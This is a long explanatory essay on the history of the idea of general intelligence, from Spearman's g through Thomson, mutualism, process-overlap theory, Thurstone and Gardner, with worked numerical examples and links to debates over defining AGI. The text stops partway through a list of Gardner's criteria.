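# Is there a single general intelligence that AI systems could have? The debate over what intelligence is, 1904 to 2026

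## What is being asked, and when minds can be ranked

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on other kinds too, and he proposed a single factor of general intelligence, *g*, to explain the pattern. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the phrase for a goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a machine that can deal with many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. The two fields have mostly discussed general intelligence separately. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds this surprising because psychologists already had a working definition. In both fields, the phrase may name one quantity, which a machine could have more of than a person, or it may be a loose label for many separate abilities that no single number can rank.

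By late 2026 the answers were far apart. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al. 2026), which the AI researcher Yann LeCun co-wrote, holds that even human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way". Huang gave no definition or test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), so it is hard to say whether the two positions conflict. A machine could be versatile enough to justify Huang's announcement and still fall far short of generality as LeCun understands it, which includes tasks that no human can do.

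### The vocabulary

Much of the evidence consists of correlations. Two sets of scores correlate positively when those who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Correlations range from −1 to 1, where 0 means that high scores on one go with neither high nor low scores on the other. People's scores come from mental tests, and AI systems' scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that developers and outside testers use to score and compare systems.

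*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) collects the usual definitions of three further terms for kinds of machine. Narrow AI performs one task or a small set of tasks, sometimes far better than any person. The chess program Deep Blue is the standard example. AGI usually means AI that is, in the words of the research company Google DeepMind, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

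Definitions of AGI differ more than this suggests. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and OpenAI has elsewhere written of systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to both phrases in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She asked of the second, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Her objection to the first was that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so a definition built on it contains a value judgement.

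People often place narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence on one line, with humanity somewhere along it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, call this the linear model of intelligence. They point out that talk of intelligence growing exponentially depends on this model, because a curve needs a vertical axis. Deep Blue beat the world champion at chess, yet it sits below every ordinary adult on the line because it could do nothing else. The line therefore combines how well a system performs with how many things it can do, and a system can have much of one and little of the other. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which has superhuman performance but almost no breadth, with the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but usable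 for almost anything one could put into words.

### Three meanings of the phrase

In psychology, general intelligence is a statistical factor. Researchers give many tests to many people, find that the scores correlate, and calculate how much of the pattern a single number per person would reproduce. The factor describes differences within a population, so testers cannot extract it from one person's scores or from a population of equally brilliant people, whose scores would not vary. Krakauer stresses that the term in this sense describes the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, compares general intelligence to physical fitness. Good runners tend to be better than average at other sports, perhaps partly because of their lung capacity. An analyst could extract a fitness factor from the results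 of a sports day, but it would not show whether the human body can do things that were not tested, such as fly.

General intelligence can also mean breadth, a wide range of competence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a mind is more general the more kinds of goals it can reach and the more kinds of surroundings it can reach them in. Breadth is a property of an individual mind, so a tester with enough tasks could establish it without comparing that mind with others.

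The phrase can also mean one underlying ability that produces the breadth. *Generative AI vs. AGI*, a survey of the strengths and weaknesses of language models, describes psychologists as looking past practical capabilities for the "deeper underlying capabilities" that make them possible (*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) 

traces the search back to Spearman, and describes later psychologists as moving towards many-sided theories). Krakauer calls an ability of this kind psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the test scores to correlate, and separates it from psychometric *g*, which is only the statistical regularity. If such an ability exists, then strengthening it should improve performance on many tasks at once, including tasks for which nobody trained the system.

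A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Suppose some pocket calculators differ only in chip speed, and each is scored on how many additions, multiplications and square roots it completes in a minute. Scores on the three operations would correlate almost perfectly, and chip speed would explain the correlation. The calculators would therefore have a statistical factor with a single cause, but almost no breadth. If a company put a thousand specialist programs behind one menu, the product would have breadth even if the programs shared no common ability.

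Actual positions divide in the same way. Krakauer lists several theories whose supporters accept the statistical factor in some form but deny that any single capacity lies behind it, among them Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory of 1916. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept breadth but reject the single capacity. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google comes closer to affirming one, at least for machines. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider competence along the way. Musser adds that this does not hold for people, since some patients with brain damage lose their grasp of words but can still do mathematics or play chess. A single ability might therefore produce a language model's breadth but not a human's.

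### Ranking three minds

Ordinary language suggests that even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind could still be smarter than another, rather than just better at some things. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) study words whose application depends on several underlying dimensions, and how those dimensions combine when a speaker compares two things. "Healthy" is a plausible example. One person may have a better heart but worse knees than another, yet some people are clearly healthier than others.

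A small example shows what such comparisons require. A tester scores three imaginary minds from 0 to 10 on mathematics, conversation and planning:

| Mind | Mathematics | Conversation | Planning | Average, equal weights | Average, conversation counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5.33 | 4.50 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.25 |

A and B both beat C on all three abilities, so they rank above it under any set of positive weights, however much mathematics matters compared with conversation. The order of A and B depends on the weights. With equal weights, A is ahead, 5.33 to 5. If conversation counts double, A's average is (9 + 2 + 2 + 5) / 4 = 4.5 and B is ahead.

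If mathematics has weight *w*₁ and conversation has weight *w*₂, A's weighted total exceeds B's by 4*w*₁ − 3*w*₂. Planning doesn't affect the difference, because A and B tie on it. A therefore ranks higher whenever conversation has less than four-thirds the weight of mathematics. People who disagree about the exact weights can still agree on the ranking, as long as their weights all fall on the same side of that ratio.

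"Smarter than" can thus have a clear meaning for some pairs of minds even if intelligence has many dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any formula that reduces a mind to one score, somebody can construct another about equally plausible formula that gives a very different result. Their argument applies to A and B but not to A and C, because every formula that rewards higher scores ranks A and C in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also grant that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", which is a comparison that holds when the weights change.

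The ranking of A and B depends on the scale of the scores as well as the weights. An average treats the gap between 5 and 9 in mathematics as four times the gap between 4 and 5. If the scores show only who is better, the tester could relabel A's 9 as a 6 without changing anyone's position in mathematics. A's equal-weight average would then fall to 4.33, below B's. A would still rank above C under any relabelling that preserves the order of the scores.

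One response is to ignore the size of the gaps. The mathematical paper *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares two artificial agents only by the sets of environments in which each outperforms the other. According to the paper, the size of a victory means little because any environment has a twin that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times larger. Simply counting victories leaves A and B level, with one win each and a tie. Counting can also produce a circular ranking. If three more minds have scores P (3, 2, 1), Q (2, 1, 3) and R (1, 3, 2), then P beats Q on two of the three abilities, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two.

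The problem goes beyond this example, as follows from a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. The theorem also applies to minds, with abilities in place of voters. With three or more minds, and scores that give only an order on each ability, no rule produces a complete and consistent ranking for every possible set of scores while also meeting three modest conditions: a mind that wins on every ability ranks above the one it beats, the order of two minds depends only on how those two perform, and no single ability always decides the order. Anyone who wants a ranking must therefore relax at least one of these requirements. The mildest option is to leave pairs like A and B unranked. Another is to claim that a point in mathematics and a point in conversation are comparable amounts of something, which makes weighted averages legitimate but needs its own defence.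 The ultrafilter paper instead uses infinitely many environments and fixes in advance which sets of them are decisive. Its method ranks every pair or declares a tie, but a different choice of decisive sets can give a different order.

A more radical objection would rule out ranking even in the easy cases. According to *Extended Intelligence* (2022), intelligence is so bound to particular contexts and tasks that it can't be measured on a common scale across agents: "There is no 'general task' on which competence can be assessed." On this view, *g* measures only a disposition to do well on tests in classroom-like settings. If that is right, a 9 for A and a 4 for C in the same column of the table may not measure the same thing. The objection is strong when two agents face a task under very different conditions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, for example, mention the unfairness of judging a language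 model by a server left in the desert without power. The objection is much weaker when a person and a program play chess on the same board under the same rules, and one of them keeps winning.

The objection does show that a ranking holds only relative to a list of abilities. If we add echolocation to the table and give C an 8 and A a 0, A no longer beats C on everything. Bostrom's phrase "of interest" lets the speaker leave echolocation out. Within such a list, his definition of superintelligence comes close to requiring a win on every dimension, so it depends little on how the abilities are weighted. The usual standard for AGI, "most cognitive tasks", depends heavily on weights, because whether a system meets it depends on how one divides cognition into tasks and which tasks count for more.

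How often one mind beats another on every ability depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated. If abilities were statistically independent and ties never occurred, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds would win on all of *k* abilities would be 2 × (1/2)^*k*. That is one in four for three abilities and one in 512 for ten, so with ten abilities almost every comparison would depend on how they were weighted. Positive correlations raise the chance. If minds fall in the same order on every ability, any two can be ranked, and the weights don't affect the order.

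## One factor in human test scores, and what could produce it (from 1904)

Human abilities are partly connected. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman tried to measure how closely they are connected and to find out whether a single factor could explain the connection.

He started with the 24 oldest children at a village school. He measured how finely each child could tell apart pitches, shades and weights, and collected three rankings of the children's intelligence, one for cleverness in school and two for common sense outside it. The nine correlations between the three senses and the three rankings were all positive and averaged 0.38.

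Spearman thought the true connection was stronger, because measurement errors pull correlations towards zero. His correction divides the observed correlation between two things by √(*a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the correlations between repeated measurements of each thing. He tested it by having a man and a woman each fire several rounds at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated 0.74 with each other, the woman's 0.36, and the man's with the woman's 0.52. The correction gives 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, which is right, since both had aimed at the same bands.

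He then treated the three intelligence rankings as repeated measurements of one thing, and the three senses as repeated measurements of another. The rankings correlated 0.55 with each other on average and the senses 0.25, so the corrected correlation was 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), again about 1. Spearman concluded that what the rankings had in common was the same as what the senses had in common. The evidence for this was thin, because in a group of 24 a single correlation of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.2, so another class could easily have produced a different result.

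A further pattern came from 22 boys at a preparatory school, all of them learning music. These are the correlations Spearman observed:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
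| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Classics correlates best with everything else, French comes next, and music is at or near the bottom of every column. Spearman called this order a hierarchy. A common function would produce it if success depended on that function heavily in classics and less in music. He concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", where the words in brackets allowed for most of the later theories. He put off the question of what the function was.

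### Extracting the factor

Suppose that four tests depend on a general factor, *g*, to different degrees. Each person's score on a test is a mixture of that person's *g* and something specific to the test:

score = loading × *g* + specific part

If *g* and the scores are all on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the loading is the correlation between the test and *g*. (Variance measures how spread out scores are.) If the specific parts have nothing to do with *g* or with each other, two tests have only *g* in common, and the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give six correlations:

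| Pair of tests | Product of loadings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |

In 1904 Spearman relied on the order of the correlations. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, describes the more exact test that he used later. One divides the four tests into two pairs and multiplies the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. There are three ways to do this:

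- 1 with 2, and 3 with 4: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- 1 with 3, and 2 with 4: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- 1 with 4, and 2 with 3: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products agree because each contains all four loadings once, and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168. If tests 1 and 2 were both vocabulary tests, they would share something besides *g*, and their correlation might be 0.70. The first product would then be 0.21 while the others stayed at 0.168, and a single factor would no longer fit. In Spearman's own table, the products for the four school subjects are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. These are fairly close for a sample of 22 boys.

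Later, larger studies showed that one factor can't explain all the correlations between test scores. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) gives the example of vocabulary and reading comprehension, which correlate more strongly with each other than with mental rotation. Current models therefore usually combine *g* with group factors, such as verbal or spatial ability, that affect only some tests.

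A researcher has only the correlations and must work back to the loadings. For test 1, the squared loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The squared loading is the share of a test's variance that *g* accounts for. In the example, this is 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent for the four tests, or 43.5 percent on average.

Many researchers, including some who now study the scores of language models, calculate the first principal component instead. This is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation in the results. For the four tests, the best weights are about 0.55, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.43, and the component captures 57 percent of the total variance. It captures more than *g* does because it is a sum of actual scores, so it includes some of what is specific to each test. It would capture 25 percent if the four tests were unrelated, and 100 percent if they ranked and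 spaced everyone identically. According to Krakauer, it typically captures 40 to 60 percent in human data.

Psychologists discovered that people's scores on different tests correlate positively. Kovacs and Conway point out that, by a theorem of algebra, any table of wholly positive correlations yields a general factor on which every test loads positively. The factor therefore summarizes these correlations in a single number per person but doesn't explain them.

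### The same correlations from thousands of separate processes

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to dispute the inference from the pattern of correlations to its cause. The score on each imaginary test was the total shown by a set of dice. Two tests that share dice will correlate, and the correlation equals the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the two set sizes. Tests with 20 and 21 dice, five of them shared, have a correlation of 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.244.

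Thomson designed ten tests that used 145 dice. Of these, 36 counted towards more than one test, but none counted towards more than five of the ten, so the tests had no general factor. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys. The results passed the criterion that Spearman was then using to prove that a general factor existed. Thomson estimated that researchers would need more than a thousand real subjects to begin to distinguish his table of correlations from one with a general factor. He warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, and claimed that Spearman's calculations couldn't settle whether it existed.

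Thomson had chosen by hand which dice each test would share. When Spearman objected with examples of prearranged cards and coins, Thomson replied that the criterion still failed to detect the difference. In his later work he left the arrangement to chance. This became his sampling theory, in which the mind has a very large number of small independent processes that he called bonds. Each test draws on a random sample of them.

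In the four-test example, suppose a mind has 10,000 processes, and the tests draw on 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent of them. Test 1 uses 6,400 processes and test 2 uses 4,900. By chance, test 2 will use about 49 percent of the processes in test 1, or 3,136. The dice formula then gives a correlation of 3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56. Tests 3 and 4 share about 900 processes, so their correlation is 900 / √(3,600 × 2,500) = 0.30. In general, tests that draw on shares *p* and *q* have a correlation of √(*p* × *q*). The shares here are the squares of the earlier loadings, so all six correlations match the earlier ones, and the three products are again 0.168.

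Thomson's model still contains a kind of general quantity. If we add up the strength of all 10,000 processes in each person, the total correlates 0.8 with test 1, 0.7 with test 2, and so on, just as *g* did. Tredoux objects on these grounds that Thomson never got rid of general ability. Tredoux argues that a process that can contribute to any test is already a small general ability, and that Thomson merely assumed thousands of them.

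The objection has some force, but the two theories predict different effects of change. An increase in Spearman's *g* would raise all four scores, while an improvement in one of Thomson's processes would barely affect any of them. Under Thomson's theory, two people with the same total could also have quite different strengths, whereas two people with the same *g* have the same amount of the same thing. *Measuring mental capacity* compares the models and finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works, so choosing between them requires evidence from outside the table of correlations.

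Some of that evidence counts against Thomson. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues report three objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. If a test's loading on *g* reflects how many processes the test uses, narrow tests should have low loadings, but some have high ones. Tests that look unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning one's memory, can correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and leaves others intact, whereas losing widely shared processes should weaken every ability a little.

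### Mutualism: abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, in which the abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as a child develops. They compare the mind to a lake. If ecologists measured water quality, plant life and fish in many lakes, they might find that lakes which did well on one measure also did well on the others. Because clear water helps plants and plants help fish, the ecologists could explain this without supposing that each lake had some quantity of lake energy.

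Cognitive processes may support each other in the same way. Better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies for thinking, and better strategies make memory more efficient. In the model, each process *x*ᵢ grows according to the equation

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

The first part describes a process growing by itself. It grows quickly at a rate set by *a*ᵢ and then levels off at a limit *K*ᵢ, which stands for resources such as the size and speed of the brain systems involved. The second part adds the help it gets from every other process *x*ⱼ, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the strength of that help. Growth stops when

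*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

so the final level of each process is its own limit plus a contribution from all the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues ran the model for 1,000 simulated people with 16 processes each. When the limits were unrelated and the processes didn't help each other, the final levels didn't correlate. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if a common cause such as brain speed set them all, the final levels correlated at about 0.5. When the limits were unrelated but every process helped every other with a strength of 0.05, the final levels also correlated at about 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the data well.

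Solving the equations for this last run shows where the correlation comes from. The final level of a process is (*K*ᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05. With an average limit of 3, a typical process ends at 12, four times what it would have reached alone. Raising a child's limit for one process by 1 point raises that process's final level by about 1.14 points and each of the other 15 by about 0.19. The sum of the limits behaves like *g*, but one child's sum may be high because of memory and another's because of language.

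The positive correlations remained when about a fifth of the interactions were harmful instead of helpful. When processes helped others in their own group more than those outside it, the model reproduced the group factors found in real test data. The model also fits a 1949 study that found almost no correlation between children's test performance in their first three years and at 18. In the model, final levels don't depend on starting levels or speed of growth, so early scores should predict little about later ones.

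This kind of simulation shows only that mutual help would be enough to produce the correlations. The run with a common cause gave much the same results, and van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that some versions of their model are statistically equivalent to a standard factor model.

### Process overlap: a few processes that most tests need

Kovacs and Conway return to Thomson's idea of overlap, but they specify which processes overlap instead of relying on random sampling. They argue that a person answering a test item needs some processes specific to its subject matter, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distracting responses. In their account, scores on verbal and spatial tests correlate because both kinds of test require executive processes.

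One of their examples is a number series that begins 2, 4, 8. The obvious next number is 16, but the answer choices are 9, 12, 14 and 20. The solver has to suppress 16 and find another rule, such as gaps of 2, 4 and 6, which gives 14. Psychologists class this as a numerical item, but items made of words or shapes can require the same suppression.

In the theory, strength in one process can make up for weakness in another only if both belong to the same domain. A person must meet the demands of each domain separately, so the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of meeting each one. Suppose two people have a 50 and a 90 percent chance of meeting an item's verbal demands. If both have a 95 percent chance of meeting its executive demands, their chances of answering correctly are 47.5 and 85.5 percent. If both have only a 30 percent chance of meeting the executive demands,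 the figures are 15 and 27 percent, so the same gap in verbal ability makes much less difference to the result. Kovacs and Conway call this a bottleneck. It would explain why *g* accounts for more of the variance among people with lower scores, a pattern that Spearman discovered.

Research on memory gives the theory some independent support. In a simple span test, people repeat a list of items. In a complex span test, they also do something else between items, such as reading sentences aloud. Verbal and spatial versions of complex span correlate with each other much more than verbal and spatial versions of simple span, which suggests that the different tests share a need to hold a goal in mind while busy. In experiments by the neuroscientist John Duncan, people watched two streams of letters and digits and had to switch streams at a signal. Many people who scored low on fluid reasoning, the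 ability to solve unfamiliar problems, failed to switch, although they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards.

This theory comes closer to a general ability than Thomson's does, because it holds that nearly every test draws on the same small set of processes. If those processes were all one process, the theory would be hard to distinguish from a theory of *g*. Kovacs and Conway argue that the processes are separate, because tasks that supposedly measure executive control often correlate only weakly with each other. When they simulated test scores from their model, which contains no single ability, a general factor still fitted the results.

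They also point out that a process can be essential to a test without contributing to *g*. Solving a puzzle with coloured shapes requires colour vision, but if everyone tested sees colours equally well, colour vision explains none of the differences in their scores. Since *g* describes only differences between people, a correct theory of it could still leave out much of what enables people to do so many things.

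### The case for taking *g* seriously

All of these theories are consistent with the correlations, and *g* varies less from one set of tests to another than one would expect of an arbitrary average. Krakauer cites a study in which the factors from different test batteries correlated above 0.95, although psychologists had built the batteries independently to measure different abilities. So *g* depends little on which tests a psychologist chooses, provided they are varied enough. Thomson's theory also predicts this, because two large and varied batteries would each draw on most of the mind's processes, and both factors would come close to the same total.

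*G* also predicts how people do at school and at work and, to some extent, their health. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with *g* at the top, and adds that more specific abilities improve long-term forecasts. A measure can predict well without being a single cause. Kovacs and Conway compare *g* to socioeconomic status, which combines things like income and education and is useful for forecasting, though nobody thinks it produces a person's income.

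Biological evidence bears more directly on the cause. Tredoux gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence in adults, so each accounts for about 16 percent of the variance in the other. Kovacs and Conway cite a study in which the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, explains about 10 percent of the variance in *g*. These effects are real and extend to a wide range of abilities, which would be hard to explain if *g* were a mere accident of test design. But they are far too small for either property to be *g* itself. Brain imaging has not found a better candidate. The regions associated with *g* vary with the battery of tests, even though *g* scores barely change.

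Kovacs and Conway regard brain damage as the best evidence against a single ability at work in every test. If people used the same ability for vocabulary and mental rotation, an injury could not impair one without the other, yet some injuries impair only vocabulary and others only mental rotation. This argument works against a single ability, but it is weaker against Jensen, who held that *g* was a property, such as speed, that all mental processes might share, rather than a mental process itself. A local injury could damage one process without slowing the rest of the brain.

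Changes in test scores over time are a separate difficulty for *g*. During the twentieth century, average scores on some tests of fluid reasoning rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores in vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. If *g* had risen that much, vocabulary scores should have risen too, because vocabulary tests also load heavily on *g*. Defenders of *g* can answer that the gains were in specific abilities. If so, scores on reasoning tests can rise greatly without much change in *g*, and such a rise is poor evidence that general intelligence has increased.

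### The charge of reification

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known attack on *g* in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his followers of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. He argued that they had calculated a number from a table of correlations and then described it as a single entity in the brain by which people could be ranked. Gould added that the mathematics didn't require a general factor, because several group factors could describe the same table. In modern data too, a model with correlated group factors and no *g* fits at least as well as one that puts *g* above them.

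Thomson (1951) had already made this charge in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, which includes a section on the danger of "reifying" factors. Kovacs and Conway (2019) make the related argument that positing *g* creates an "illusion of explanation". On their account, an IQ score is an index of specific abilities, and saying that people do well on many tests because they have high *g* is like saying that prices rose because the price index did.

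Spearman had anticipated part of this criticism in 1904. He wrote that two men's fortunes may rise and fall together because they own the same shares, or two things may be connected through a complicated interaction of forces, as people then believed sunspots and the weather were. His method measured what two things had in common without deciding which kind of connection it was, much as physicists had measured electricity before they knew what it was. The criticism fits his later work better, where he proposed that *g* was a kind of mental energy.

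Tredoux replies that the charge of positing hidden causes applies more strongly to Thomson than to Spearman, because Thomson's bonds are also unobserved and there are thousands of them. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to hidden causes as such, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint that the correlations can't show which hidden causes exist. That complaint applies equally to Spearman's *g*, Thomson's bonds and the mutual help of van der Maas and colleagues.

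In 1950 Thomson wrote that the dispute would disappear if everyone agreed that factors were only statistical coefficients, perhaps no more real than a cost-of-living index. He conceded that *g* might still come to have "a very real existence" in the sense of being useful and influential in people's lives. According to Tredoux, he removed the concession from the next edition a year later.

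## Several intelligences: Thurstone, Gardner and other species (from 1938)

Gould's mathematical point, that several factors can describe the same correlations as one, was decades old when he made it. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), L. L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, compared factors to forces. A physicist can treat a particle's acceleration as the effect of one force, or of three forces along three axes, whichever is more convenient. For the same reason, Thurstone thought it pointless to ask how many factors there "really" are when one is enough to fit the data.

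He pictured each test as an arrow. The closer the directions of two arrows, the more strongly the tests correlate. Factors are axes that the analyst lays over the arrows, and a test's loadings give its position along each axis. Rotating the axes changes every loading but doesn't change the arrows or the correlations.

Suppose that two verbal tests correlate 0.56 with each other, as do two spatial tests, while correlations between a verbal and a spatial test run from 0.25 to 0.32. Here are three sets of loadings that reproduce these correlations:

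| Test | General | Verbal versus spatial | Verbal, axes at 90° | Spatial, axes at 90° | Verbal, axes at 60° | Spatial, axes at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Reading | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Mental rotation | 0.69 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Paper folding | 0.61 | −0.35 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.70 |

The first pair of columns has a general factor. In the second pair, the analyst has rotated the axes by 45 degrees, which replaces the general factor with a verbal and a spatial one. Both pairs give a correlation of 0.56 between vocabulary and reading (0.69 × 0.61 + 0.40 × 0.35 in the first, 0.77 × 0.68 + 0.21 × 0.18 in the second).

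Thurstone chose between rotations by looking for simple structure, his term for a pattern in which each test loads on as few factors as possible and has loadings near zero on the rest. The second description comes close, but loadings of about 0.2 remain. To remove them, the analyst has to run one axis through the verbal arrows and the other through the spatial arrows, which are only 60 degrees apart. This removes the general factor from the loadings, but axes less than 90 degrees apart represent correlated factors, and at 60 degrees the correlation between the verbal and spatial factors is 0.5.

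### Thurstone's primary abilities

Thurstone's first large study, *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), gave 56 tests to volunteer college students. He found several abilities, most of them only weakly correlated. Holzinger and Harman (1938) reanalysed his correlations with the bi-factor method, which gives every test a loading on a general factor as well as on a group factor. Their group factors agreed closely with his, so the abilities didn't depend on leaving out the general factor.

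*Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (Thurstone and Thurstone, 1941) reported a larger study in the Chicago schools, based on the scores of 710 eighth-grade children, aged about 14, who had completed 60 tests over eleven days. Six abilities were clear enough for practical use: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, rote memory and induction, which means finding the rule behind a series or code. Some of the distinctions between them were sharp. A test of picking synonyms from a printed list loaded 0.68 on verbal comprehension and about 0 on word fluency, while a test of thinking up synonyms for easy words loaded about 0 on verbal comprehension and 0.51 on word fluency.

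All 15 correlations between the six abilities were positive, though some were tiny. They ranged from 0.03 to 0.43. Among 437 children who took a shorter battery of 21 tests, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.55. In both groups, one further factor accounted for most of these correlations. It is a second-order factor, because it comes from the correlations between abilities instead of those between tests. Its loadings were:

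| Ability | 710 children | 437 children |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Induction | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Word fluency | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Space | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Number | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Rote memory | 0.14 | 0.47 |

Thurstone and Thurstone wrote that their findings "seem to support Spearman's claim for a general intellective factor", although they doubted Spearman would welcome their support. They also thought the factor might reflect the children's maturity. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Factorial analysis of Thurstone's seven primary abilities* (1943) also found a general factor among 170 first-year engineering students. But the factor's loadings differ a good deal between the two groups of children. It accounts for 2 percent of the variance in rote memory in one group and 22 percent in the other.

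Thurstone also objected that the definition of *g* changed with the battery of tests. A researcher could assemble several batteries that each had a single common factor, and the statistics would not show which of those factors was the general one. The objection holds for small batteries of similar tests but is weaker for large, varied ones, whose general factors agree closely.

The Thurstones' practical proposal stands either way. They wanted schools to replace the single IQ with a profile of six scores, because two children with the same mental age could be entirely different people. Anyone who needed one number could average the six, with whatever weights seemed useful.

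### The three-level hierarchy

Thurstone (1944) suggested in *Second-order factors* that such factors might reconcile the competing theories of intelligence. They largely did, and according to Education Next's *Reframing the Mind*, most psychologists came to favour hierarchical models.

The best-known version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Narrow abilities, such as spelling or the speed of mental rotation, are at the bottom, broad abilities, such as visual processing, are above them, and *g* is at the top. As Krakauer notes, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues based a proposed definition of AGI on this hierarchy in 2025.

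Cattell proposed two of the broad abilities, fluid and crystallised. People use fluid ability on unfamiliar problems, while crystallised ability consists of what they have already learned, such as vocabulary and facts. Cattell explained the correlation between the two by proposing that people use fluid ability to acquire crystallised ability, so those with more of the first tend to build up more of the second. Fluid ability usually declines from early adulthood, while vocabulary can keep growing for decades, so a single score for each person would not show this difference between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old.

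Carroll and Horn disagreed about the top level of the theory that carries both their names. Carroll thought the evidence supported a general factor, *g*, whereas Horn rejected *g* and regarded the broad abilities as the highest real level. Both could accept the same correlations between the broad abilities.

### Gardner's criteria

Howard Gardner, a Harvard psychologist, started from different evidence. After a decade studying patients with brain damage, he proposed in *Frames of Mind* (1983, reissued in 2011) that people have several relatively separate intelligences. His list now has eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist (distinguishing plants, animals and other natural things).

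To qualify, an ability must help people to solve problems and to find new ones, and it must matter in some culture. Gardner ruled out the ability to recognise faces at this stage. He then judged the remaining candidates by eight criteria:

- Brain damage can destroy the ability while sparing others, or spare it while destroying others.
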